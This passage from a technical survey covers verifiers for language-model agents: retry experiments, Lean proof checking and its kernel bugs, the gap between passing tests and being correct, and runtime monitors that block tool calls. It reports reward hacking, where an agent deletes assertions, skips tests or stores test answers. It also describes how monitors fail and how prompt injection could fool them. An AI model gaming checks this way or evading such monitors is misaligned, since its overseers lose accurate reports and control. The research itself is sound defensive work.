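| The same, plus valid commands, in labelled fields | 36 | 29 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the list of valid commands. Knowing where the plan had failed helped little, and the labelled format made almost no difference. In a smaller test on 15 games, neither model won more games with eight calls than with four when it received only the basic message.

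This doesn't contradict the older finding, because VeriHarness had no comparison group that started afresh. The list also gave the model information about the game that it could not have inferred from the original prompt. In the game with the spork, the list included the winning command.

Several other experiments in 2026 did include fresh tries, in which the model doesn't see its earlier attempts, and feedback did not beat them. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave small Qwen models up to eight retries on 378 Python problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 74.9% with fresh tries and 68.8% when it saw its failed program and the test output. At 7 billion parameters, the two methods were statistically tied. The smallest model scored 12.2 points higher with feedback than with no retries, so feedback would have looked successful if the study had not also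 tested fresh tries.

Verma's explanation is that a model anchors on its own failed attempt. When shown it, the models wrote a nearly identical program in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% when they started afresh.

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, studied harder cases, in which a small model had already written eight programs and none had passed. The models solved 26 of 290 cases when they started afresh, and also 26 when they were shown their failed program along with facts from running it. They solved only eight when they were shown the failed program alone. Accurate facts therefore offset the harm of showing the failed program, but did no better than starting afresh.

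Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, found much the same with formal proofs in Lean, whose checker reports an error when a proof fails. For each problem, they took a failed proof, varied what the model saw of it, and allowed four new attempts.

| Problems solved | Qwen3.6-27B (of 167) | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B (of 137) |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh try | 45 | 34 |
| Error message only | 41 | 30 |
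| Failed proof only | 18 | 14 |
| Failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| Failed proof of a different theorem | 42 | 33 |

A failed proof of a different theorem did little harm, so prompt length does not explain the drop. DeepSeek-Prover copied its own failed proof exactly in 60.8% of attempts. The error message helped Qwen mainly when the failed proof used obsolete Lean syntax, a specific mistake that the message could identify. When the prompt left out the failed proof, an error message from an unrelated problem worked about as well as the correct one.

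The experiments suggest that leaving a failed attempt in the prompt makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake, while feedback helps if it supplies information the model lacks. A controller should therefore pass on valid alternatives when its checker can list them. If the checker can report only a failure, starting again without the failed attempt takes less compute and, in these tests, worked at least as well.

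These tests used small or mid-sized models, and Li and Li turned off Qwen's extended reasoning, so the advice may not apply to the strongest models. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) reports a much larger gain for Claude Opus, whose rate of correct proofs about programs rose from 54.5% to 97.5% with verifier feedback. But the 54.5% is the rate for the model's first answers, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

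### Who writes the verifier

*MATHCONSTRUCT* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) contains 121 competition problems that require constructing a mathematical object with certain properties. One requires a 10-by-10 matrix with zeros on the diagonal, positive numbers everywhere else, and a rank (number of independent rows) of at most three. Finding such a matrix takes insight, but a short program can check each property.

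OpenAI's o3-mini solved 60.54% of the problems when the only feedback was whether its answer could be parsed, and 66.94% when it also received feedback from the true verifiers. Balunović and colleagues treat the second figure as an upper bound on what the model could score by writing its own verifiers. In their initial trials, models could not write correct ones.

The benchmark's human-written verifiers also contained mistakes. They had gone through unit tests and peer review, but a later check led the team to drop five problems and correct the verifiers for five more. By then GPT-5 scored 82.0%, so on this benchmark a stronger model raised the score more than perfect checking had for o3-mini.

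Gundawar and colleagues had more success getting a model to write the checks. They asked GPT-4 Turbo to write critics for their scheduling tasks, and after minor repairs, such as fixing syntax, these worked as well as the benchmarks' own code. The prompt described what each critic was for, and one set of critics served a whole domain. In MathConstruct, by contrast, each problem needs its own verifier, which has to be written and reviewed and can be reused only on variations of that problem.

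Bhat and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write verifiers from the policy for a telecom agent. In one version, the model also wrote a formal specification and a machine-checked proof that the verifiers matched it. The agent scored 83.77% with these verifiers, 87.70% with verifiers that people had validated, and 32.17% with none. A person still has to confirm that the specification matches the policy, and the policy itself can be wrong. It allowed the agent to add "at most 2GB" of data in a case where the task required exactly 2GB, which Bhat and colleagues discovered only by examining records of the agent's work.

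### The claim that language models cannot plan

The LLM-Modulo proposal also made a stronger claim, that language models cannot plan or check plans by themselves. Kambhampati and colleagues argued that the models retrieve plans instead of working them out. Without a worked example, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 Blocksworld problems, but only one of 600 after they disguised the names in the problems, which does not affect a conventional planner. They also argued that a system that takes the same time to produce each token cannot be doing principled reasoning.

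The evidence has since changed. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new problems, some with hundreds of blocks, from eight planning domains. They didn't let the models use tools, and they checked every plan with VAL, a sound plan validator.

| Problems solved, out of 360 | Normal names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
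| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini often recognised a familiar puzzle behind the random names, so memory may have helped. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems than before. This is hard to reconcile with the view that models only retrieve plans. The argument about time per token is also weaker now that models can write tens of thousands of reasoning tokens before answering.

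The case for an external check has held up better than the claim about planning. Gemini failed on 115 of the 360 problems, and its plans are not guaranteed to be valid. *LeanPlan* (2026) acknowledges that frontier models now compete with conventional planners but states that their plans still need external validation.

A conventional planner is also more efficient when someone has already formalised the problem. The planners that Corrêa and colleagues ran on a single processor core typically solved problems within seconds, while the language models used orders of magnitude more energy. A language model has the advantage when the request is in ordinary language or leaves out details that a planner would need.

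## Proof checkers and software tests as assessors

A plan validator needs someone to describe the domain formally before it can check anything. In mathematics and programming, much of that work is already done, because mathematicians have built large libraries of formal definitions and most software projects come with tests. Proof checkers and tests now do work that people used to do by reading. A machine-checked proof covers more than a test suite because it applies to every case its statement describes, not only the inputs that somebody chose to try.

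### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people and language models can also write mathematical statements and proofs. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft. Its shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that new proofs can use (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

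Take a statement that is obviously true: if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold. A model might submit this attempt:

```
theorem swap_and (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro
  · exact h.left
  · exact h.right
```

The first line, the statement, introduces two propositions, assumes a proof `h` that both hold, and gives the goal after the last colon. The second line splits the goal into two parts, q and then p. The third line should prove q, but it uses the left half of `h`, which proves p.

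Lean treats each proposition as a type and each proof of it as an object of that type. It therefore reports a type mismatch, much as an ordinary compiler does when a program puts a word where a number belongs. The message gives the line, the type of `h.left` (p) and the type Lean needed there (q). The last line produces the opposite error. The controller can put both messages into the next prompt, and the repair is to swap the two halves:

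```
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

Lean's front end runs these commands to build the proof term `And.intro h.right h.left`. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks the term. Since `h` proves "p and q", `h.right` proves q and `h.left` proves p. The rule `And.intro` combines these into a proof of "q and p", which matches the statement, so the kernel accepts it. The kernel checks longer proofs in the same way.

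Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, describe this design as a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms. The error messages come from the untrusted part. A misleading message can waste a retry, but it cannot make the kernel accept a bad proof, and neither can a persuasive comment from the model. (As Li and Li found, the messages are not always worth sending back either.)

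Nobody has to read the proof to know that it is valid, because the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones, as a human referee would. People may still want to read it to understand why the theorem is true.

Two loopholes in Lean need a separate check. The keyword `sorry` lets an unfinished proof compile with only a warning, and a model can declare the statement it was supposed to prove as a new axiom. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including the one behind `sorry`, so a short script can reject proofs that use either loophole.

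### Machine-checked mathematics in 2026

Formal proofs used to take people years. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* described a complete Lean proof of Fermat's theorem that Claude wrote largely autonomously in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and proves 29,500 intermediate theorems.

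Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who was formalising the theorem himself, checked the result and wrote about it in *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. He compiled the code and ran Comparator, a tool that checks a submitted proof against a trusted copy of the statement, so he did not have to read the 13 million lines. His computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that the original proof was sound, and he wrote that mathematicians learned essentially nothing new about Fermat's theorem from the result. The same check is more useful for a new result from a model, which people have not already scrutinised in this way.

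The following month, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite groups. The human proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that the work exposed a problem in a published argument for one of the theorems, and that they worked around it.

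In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts reporting progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The next day OpenAI withdrew three of them over a sign error, and it also revised 14 others. About 45% of the 722 came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn manuscripts did not, as Buzzard notes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

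This is only weak evidence in Lean's favor. The error was in one manuscript and the other two depended on it, so there was only one independent failure. More than half of the manuscripts had no code, so an error placed at random would have had about a 55% chance of being in one of them. A better reason to expect Lean to catch a wrong sign is that, if a proof depends on the sign, the kernel rejects the step where it matters.

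Mathematicians can now use the same method on their own work. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) links to instructions that anyone with a subscription to a frontier model can follow to check a paper.

### Bugs in the checker

All of this relies on the kernel being a sound verifier, and in July 2026 it was not. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel skipped a check when it processed one complicated kind of definition. Anyone who exploited the gap could prove a contradiction, and from a contradiction every statement follows. Ramana Kumar used AI to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture this way. (The conjecture concerns a simple rule: halve a number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add one. It predicts that repeating this always leads to 1.)

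Lean users can also run a proof through an independent checker, on the theory that two programs are unlikely to share a bug. A week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, also accepted the false disproof, and it had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, was not impressed by independent checkers as a second line of defence. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel had missed. De Moura partly answered this in his postmortem, published two days later. An OpenAI model specialised in security had found several more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. But these mistakes came from a deliberate search, so they don't contradict Paulson's point about proofs that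 people had submitted as genuine.

Lean has since added more checkers. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes con-leche, which comes with a machine-checked proof of its own consistency. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so relying on it still requires some trust in that kernel. A compiler bug could also undermine con-leche, so the developers made a second version in another language, Rust. One command now runs a proof through all the checkers.

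Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge published in November 2026. Breitner also addresses the fear that an agent might look for a kernel bug instead of the proof it was asked for. He had not yet seen an agent try this without being told to.

### Checking that the statement is the right one

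The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This fails because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

That mistake would be discovered, because no valid proof of the statement exists. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) deliberately introduces one into a formal version of Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. A condition that seems to require two primes to add up to a target can therefore be met by any pair whose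 sum is no larger than the target. In Karazoupis's version, the primes 3 and 3 worked for every even target from 6 upwards. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because it did establish the formal statement.

An expert can spot such a trap in two lines of code, but some statements depend on thousands of lines. Axiom's statement of the classification relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them for the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases that fit no general family. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that they are right. If a definition described the wrong group, the theorem's list would probably omit a real one, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. This reasoning is weaker for a definition that is too broad, because the list would still include every real group.

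The Lean code sometimes proves less than the paper it comes with. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with code, Buzzard counts around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

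*The Footprint Moved*, from the small website Artificial Wasteland, reports the same problem in the site's own work. It applied four questions from Buzzard's post to the site's 26 Lean files: whether the formal statement matches the written one, whether the code compiles, whether it uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second kernel accepts it. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site were stronger than what the files proved. Software can answer the last three questions, but checking that the formal statement matches the written one requires someone who understands the mathematics.

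Lean's acceptance of a formal proof also doesn't show that the written proof is correct. A model that performs autoformalization, the translation of ordinary language into formal code, may fill a gap in the written argument or replace the argument. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that this happened with OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow, whose Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem still holds if the formal statement is right, but anyone who wants to reuse the written argument has to check it separately. The paper also proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a worst-case result and gives no estimate of how often translations go wrong.

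### Proving a program correct for every input

Developers can prove facts about programs in much the same way. De Moura's *Lean* (2026), a talk from March, describes a general-purpose AI that converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The new version passed the test suite, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input.

A program is correct only relative to a specification. A natural specification for a compression program is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. A program that leaves every file unchanged also meets this specification, so if file size matters, the specification has to include a requirement on it.

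Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, lets the programmer write the specification next to the code. For a method that should return the larger of two whole numbers, a first attempt might be:

```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= a && m >= b
```

The `ensures` line states a condition that the result must meet. Dafny turns the code and the condition into logical formulas and gives them to a solver, which tries to prove that the condition holds for every input. If the code always returns b, verification fails because b can be smaller than a, an error that a single test with the inputs 3 and 5 would have missed.

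But the specification is too weak. Code that returns |a| + |b| also satisfies it, and for 3 and 5 that code returns 8. The test would have caught this error, which the verifier accepted. The specification also has to require that m equals a or b. Running a few ordinary tests on a verified program is therefore an easy way to find gaps in its specification.

Verifiers like Dafny can also reject correct programs. The solver may not find a proof by itself, especially for loops, and the programmer or model then has to supply intermediate facts. Astrogator, a verifier for the server-configuration language Ansible, verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones on 21 code-generation tasks. It checks each program against a short formal query that reads much like ordinary language, so that the user can confirm the query matches the request without reading the program.

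The word "formal" doesn't always refer to this kind of check. *CodeGrad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that uses formal methods and requires a proof with every revision, but the proof is written in ordinary language and a second language model reviews the program. With GPT-4.1-mini as the reviewer, a small model's score on HumanEval rose from 69.5% to 88.4%. This gain comes from a stronger model's advice and from running the code, and it doesn't guarantee that the program is correct on untested inputs.

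### How much a test suite misses

Most software has no formal specification, so developers rely on tests. They can measure the gap between passing the tests and being correct by holding some tests back. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, write two solutions to each of 540 short Python problems, given the description and some of the tests. Of the 1,020 programs that passed the visible tests, 110, or about 11%, failed a larger hidden suite.

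Two language models rated the 110 failures and agreed that in 68 of them the description did not determine the result that the hidden tests required. For example, the task might be to find the largest number in a list, with no rule for an empty list. If the ratings are right, at most 42 programs, or 4%, contradicted their descriptions. These counts are rough because no person checked the ratings and one of the two raters was the AI agent that ran the study.

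Tests can also reject correct programs. Dong excluded two problems because the reference solutions failed the hidden tests. An expert audit that Dong cites found the same fault in SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems. Some of its tests required such precise numbers that correct solutions failed.

Having a model write the tests doesn't remove the problem. Other research that Dong cites found that the errors in generated tests are mostly in the expected result, which can make a correct program fail. It also found that these expected results tend to match what a program does rather than what it was supposed to do. A program can then pass a test that should have caught its bug, which may be part of why the model's own tests passed so many wrong programs in the Reflexion experiments.

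Dong also tried adding a reviewing model from a different company, which read the description, the visible tests and the program.

| Programs blocked | Failed hidden tests | Passed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Any of eight readings, standard instructions | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Any of eight readings, stronger model from the same company as the programmer | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Any of 20 readings by three kinds of model | 48.2% | 36.0% |

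The reviewer caught only 10.7% of the faulty programs in a single reading with the standard instructions. More readings caught more faulty programs but also blocked more working code. When Dong told the reviewer to look for what the visible tests did not cover, it flagged 25 of 56 faulty programs instead of 10. But after one round of revision, the share of programs that passed the hidden tests rose by only 5.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

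In another experiment, Dong compared a reviewing model with fixed checks on reports of scientific results. One fixed check traced every number back to the results file and the log of the run. It flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their sources, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared in the report and its sources. The reviewing model caught 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. Rerunning the program and comparing its output with the report missed only four of the 74 faults, all with results so close to zero that the comparison ignored the difference. Rerunning the program is an obvious check to add when it takes little compute to run.

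### Passing the tests without doing the task

A model that sees the tests can also write code that passes them without solving the general problem. A program meant to sort any list could store the three lists from the test suite and return their sorted versions. An agent with permission to edit the whole project has easier options, such as deleting an assertion, skipping a test, or catching every error so that nothing appears to fail. This is reward hacking, which Google also tracked in its training run, but here the model exploits the assessor while working on a task rather than during training.

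CrossAudit, the system Dong tested, guards against some of these shortcuts. Before it commits a revision, it rejects edits outside the part of the project under review. It also alerts the reviewing model to deleted assertions, skipped tests and new catch-all error handlers. These rules are easy to automate because they are based on changes to the project and don't require judging the model's intentions.

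Hidden tests make stored answers much less useful, as long as the tests stay hidden. If the controller reports each failure on a hidden test to the model, the model can gradually fit its program to those tests as well. It is safer to use one set of tests for feedback during the loop and keep another for the final decision.

A project's maintainers might refuse to merge even an honest patch that passes every test. The patch might duplicate an existing function, make the next change harder, or fix the reported case without fixing its cause. Maintainers look for these problems when they read a patch, but few projects have tests for them.

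## Monitors that check each action before it runs

Tests and proof checkers mostly judge work that has not yet taken effect, so the model can try again after a failure. An agent's tool calls take effect as soon as the software runs them, and a cancelled booking may be hard to restore. A monitor therefore has to check each call before it runs.

### How the check works

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe a monitor called Agent-C, which works as follows:

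1. It keeps a trace of the run, a list of every tool call so far with its inputs and output.
2. When the model proposes a call, the monitor provisionally adds it to the trace and looks up any facts that the rules need, such as who owns an order.
3. It translates the rules and the trace into logical formulas, and a solver works out whether the run could still satisfy every rule.
4. If it could, the software runs the call and records the output. If not, the monitor discards the call.

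The lookup matters because the conversation may not contain the relevant fact. In one retail test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to PayPal. The policy in the prompt prohibited this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund. When Agent-C checked the request against the payment method in the order record, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

### A rule about earlier events

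A monitor can enforce part of the airline's rule on partly flown trips by allowing a cancellation only if the agent has already checked that the passenger has flown none of the trip. For every reservation r:

G (cancel(r) → O unflown(r))

G means "at every step", and O means "at this step or an earlier one". The software records unflown(r) when the agent looks up reservation r and the record shows that none of its flights have been flown.

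The formula is written in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The standard version describes runs that never end, but an agent's run does end, so a finite-trace version suits it better. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a finite trace as a sequence of steps, each with the set of facts that hold at that step. F p ("eventually p") is true if p holds at the current step or a later one. G p, shorthand for ¬F¬p, is true if p holds at the current step and every later one. The backward-looking operator O comes from a related logic that *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses for similar rules, such as requiring approval before a deletion.

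Here is the cancellation rule applied to two runs:

| Step | Good trace | Bad trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent looks up reservation A and finds no flown flights; software records unflown(A) | Agent looks up reservation B and finds no flown flights; software records unflown(B) |
| 2 | Customer confirms | Customer confirms |
| 3 | Agent proposes cancel(A) | Agent proposes cancel(A) |
| Verdict | Allow | Block |

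In the bad trace, the customer has two reservations and the agent checked the wrong one. A rule that required only some earlier check would have allowed the cancellation, so the formula has to require a check of the reservation being cancelled.

Li and colleagues compile each formula into a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads each step, so the monitor doesn't have to reread the whole trace every time. For one reservation, the cancellation rule needs three states: unchecked, checked and violated. A lookup that finds no flown flights moves the machine from "unchecked" to "checked". A cancellation before that lookup would move it to "violated", so the monitor blocks the call. Li and colleagues apply the method to conversations instead of tool calls. Their software runs the automata on each reply before releasing it, and releases it only if it doesn't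 complete a forbidden pattern.

### Which rules blocking can enforce

The cancellation rule is a safety property: it forbids something from ever happening. A run that breaks such a rule does so at a particular step, and nothing later can undo the violation. A monitor can enforce the rule by blocking that step. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes enforcement monitors as recognising safety properties.

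A liveness property requires something to happen eventually. Suppose the airline wants the agent to read each booking back after changing it, to confirm that the database saved the change:

G (change(r) → F read(r))

Suppose an agent must eventually read a booking after changing it. If it changes the booking and then does three other things, it hasn't yet broken the rule, because it could still read the booking next. This holds however many other things it does, as long as the run can continue, so the monitor never reaches a call that it should block. Blocking those other calls wouldn't make the agent read the booking either.

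Agent-C accepts rules that require a later action, such as closing every file the agent opens. The solver lets the agent open a file because the agent could still close it later. When the agent tries to finish, the monitor adds an end marker to the trace and checks again. If a file is still open, the monitor detects the violation and the run ends with an error, but the file stays open.

Adding a deadline turns an "eventually" requirement into a safety property. If the agent must read a booking within three calls of changing it, the monitor can count the calls and block the third one unless it is the read. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) uses the same kind of countdown for traffic laws, including one that requires a car to start moving within ten seconds of a green light if the road is clear. Blocking works less well for the ten-second deadline because time passes even when the monitor blocks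 an action, so the monitor has to intervene before the ten seconds are up.

### Rules, regeneration and prediction

Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but find that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a run. AgentSpec, Agent-C and ProbGuard differ in how they judge an action and how they respond to a bad one.

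AgentSpec runs a check when a particular event occurs. Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run 422 programs. AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of them. Of the 89 programs the rules did not flag, 58 did not contain the fault the instruction asked for. The rules caught 91% of the other 364 programs.

In simulated household tasks, AgentSpec prevented every hazardous task in ten categories, while the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule covered 96 of the 250 hazardous scenarios by stopping the robot from pouring liquid onto anything except approved items such as houseplants. Wang and colleagues wrote their rules from descriptions of the risks in these benchmarks, so the results are good evidence that AgentSpec can express those risks but weak evidence that its rules would catch risks nobody had described.

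When Agent-C rejects a call, it has the model generate another. With open-weight models, it can return to the start of the rejected call and continue from there. Commercial providers don't expose the token probabilities this requires, so with closed models it sends the prompt again. Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, using formal versions of the benchmark's policies.

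| Without monitor → with Agent-C | Runs that broke no rule (%) | Safe success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9 → 100 | 71.0 → 73.6 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 → 100 | 38.0 → 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0 → 100 | 76.5 → 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 → 100 | 42.0 → 43.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7 → 100 | 25.5 → 53.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3 → 100 | 17.3 → 35.8 |

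The 100% scores follow from the design, since Agent-C runs only calls that comply with its formal rules. The safe success rate is more informative, and it rose in every row, most of all for the weakest model. (Kamath and colleagues also give overall figures for GPT-5, with conformance rising from 83.7% to 100% and safe success from 66.1% to 70.6%. No single weighting of the two domains produces both safe success figures, so the separate results are safer to use.)

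Kamath and colleagues also wrote AgentSpec versions of the same policies for Qwen3-32B. With these, 84.1% of retail runs and 79.3% of airline runs broke no rule. They point out that AgentSpec's language cannot refer to the state of the tools, such as the contents of a booking record, which many of the policies depend on. But AgentSpec's safe success rate on the airline tasks was 38.7%, slightly higher than Agent-C's, even though Agent-C complied perfectly.

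ProbGuard tries to predict violations. Wang and Wei reduce each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. They then record 30 runs of each task and count how often one situation follows another. In their stove example, the robot turned the stove on next in 31 of the 184 times it was in the kitchen with the stove off, or about 17%. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The chance S(i) of staying safe from state i is an average over the possible next states j, weighted by how likely each is:

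S(i) = Σ P(i → j) × S(j)

S is the chance of staying safe. It is 0 for an unsafe state and 1 for a task that has finished safely. The monitor intervenes if S falls below a chosen threshold. For example, if the threshold is 90% and S is 86%, the monitor adds a warning to the model's prompt. The warning gives the rule, the current situation and the predicted risk.

The prediction can be wrong if the chosen facts leave out something important, such as how the robot reached its current state. Thirty runs is also fewer than Wang and Wei's statistical guarantees require.

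### When another call is better than a refusal

Wang and Wei compared adding a warning with stopping the run altogether. The household agent used GPT-4o-mini.

| Response | Threshold for staying safe | Unsafe runs (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | n/a | 40.6 | 59.4 |
| Add a warning | 90% | 14.1 | 47.7 |
| Stop the run | 90% | 2.6 | 10.4 |
| Stop the run | 70% | 5.2 | 20.3 |
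| Stop the run | 50% | 21.4 | 41.1 |
| Stop the run | 30% | 29.2 | 49.0 |

The warning reduced unsafe runs by 65.37%. Stopping at the same threshold reduced them much further, but the agent then completed only about one task in ten. Stopping at the 30% threshold is a fairer comparison because the agent completed about as many tasks as with the warning, but it had twice as many unsafe runs. Giving the agent a chance to choose a different action was therefore better than making the monitor more lenient.

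Substitution helps most when the agent has skipped a step. In one τ-bench task, a customer wanted to return a camera, and the agent tried to open the order before identifying the customer. Stopping the run there would have left a legitimate request unfulfilled. Agent-C rejects the call and has the model generate another, which can be the missing identification step. After that step, the original call is allowed. If the request itself breaks the policy, as with the PayPal refund, no earlier step can make it permissible, so the agent should refuse.

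Agent-C also checks the replacement before running it, whereas the model can ignore ProbGuard's warning. With Qwen3-8B on the retail tasks, Agent-C's safe success rate was 42.1% when it backed up and regenerated the call, and 36.5% when it resent the prompt. The experiment always used the model's most likely tokens, which makes repeats of a rejected call likely. An agent can also respond to a block by finding another unsafe route, which is the subject of the next section.

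### Overhead and false alarms

Checking a rule usually takes little time. AgentSpec's checks took 1 to 3 milliseconds in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds on average. Wang and Wei cut ProbGuard's delay from 430 milliseconds per decision to under 50 by calculating the probabilities in advance. Regenerating calls takes longer. Qwen3-32B agents took an average of 480 seconds per task with Agent-C and 333 seconds without a monitor, though some of the extra time may have come from agents getting further with their tasks.

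False alarms are often the bigger problem. In the AgentSpec coding tests, the researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 (about 17%) harmless. Those programs all came from risky instructions, so this figure does not measure how often the rules would interrupt ordinary work.

Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules that require approval, or a similar step, before risky actions such as deleting data or transferring money. They tested the rules on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in emails and other content is meant to hijack an agent. On GPT-4o's runs, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). In the banking tasks, they flagged 79.2% of harmless runs, because those tasks routinely involve moving money.

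Much of the problem was that the user in AgentDojo sends a single message at the start and so cannot approve a proposed action later. Without evidence of approval, every rule amounted to flagging a type of action. In τ-bench, the customer and agent converse, and 1,039 of 1,980 recorded runs contained explicit permission before the agent changed anything. The same rules would probably raise fewer false alarms there.

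Kekatos and colleagues also replaced the general rule on bank transfers with a more specific one that flagged only payees who had not appeared in earlier account data. False alarms fell from 44% to 24% of harmless banking runs, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. There were only 25 harmless runs, though the drop in false alarms held up when they pooled 700 runs from many models. A rule like this depends on trustworthy records, because an attacker who can plant text that the monitor reads as account data can make a stranger look like a known payee.

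Earlier warnings can mean more false alarms. Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard on driving software that did not use a language model. At a threshold of 30%, it raised no alarms on safe drives, and its average warning came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before a violation, depending on the scenario. At 70%, the longest of these averages was 38.66 seconds, but ProbGuard raised an alarm on every safe drive.

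A monitor can also rely on an outdated fact. The airline rule would still allow a cancellation if the passenger boarded the first flight just after the agent checked the booking. A commit guard addresses this by repeating the check as part of the database write. Zheng and colleagues tested three of these guards on 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone access, while another program made a harmless or harmful change at the last moment.

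| The guard blocks the write if | Harmless changes that caused a block (%) | Operations completed safely (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100 | 29.0 |
| The record has changed since the agent read it | 80 | 38.1 |
| The conditions for the action no longer hold | 0 | 74.4 |

None of the guards allowed an unsafe write in these tests, and each check took a fraction of a millisecond. The percentages depend on the mix of changes that Zheng and colleagues chose, so they aren't estimates of how often false alarms would occur in practice.

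The second guard needs the version number of the record that the agent read. In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues took this number from the model's own proposal, and 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes because some models wrote a wrong number that happened to match the changed record. No unsafe writes occurred when the software tracked the number itself.

The third guard is the most precise, but only if someone has listed all the conditions that matter. Zheng and colleagues tested it on five more hazards that its conditions did not cover, such as deleting a file that another job had just started to use, and it let all five through. The second guard blocked three of them because they changed the record it monitored. A less precise check can therefore catch some dangers that nobody thought to write down, but it also blocks many harmless actions.

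## What happens after an action is blocked

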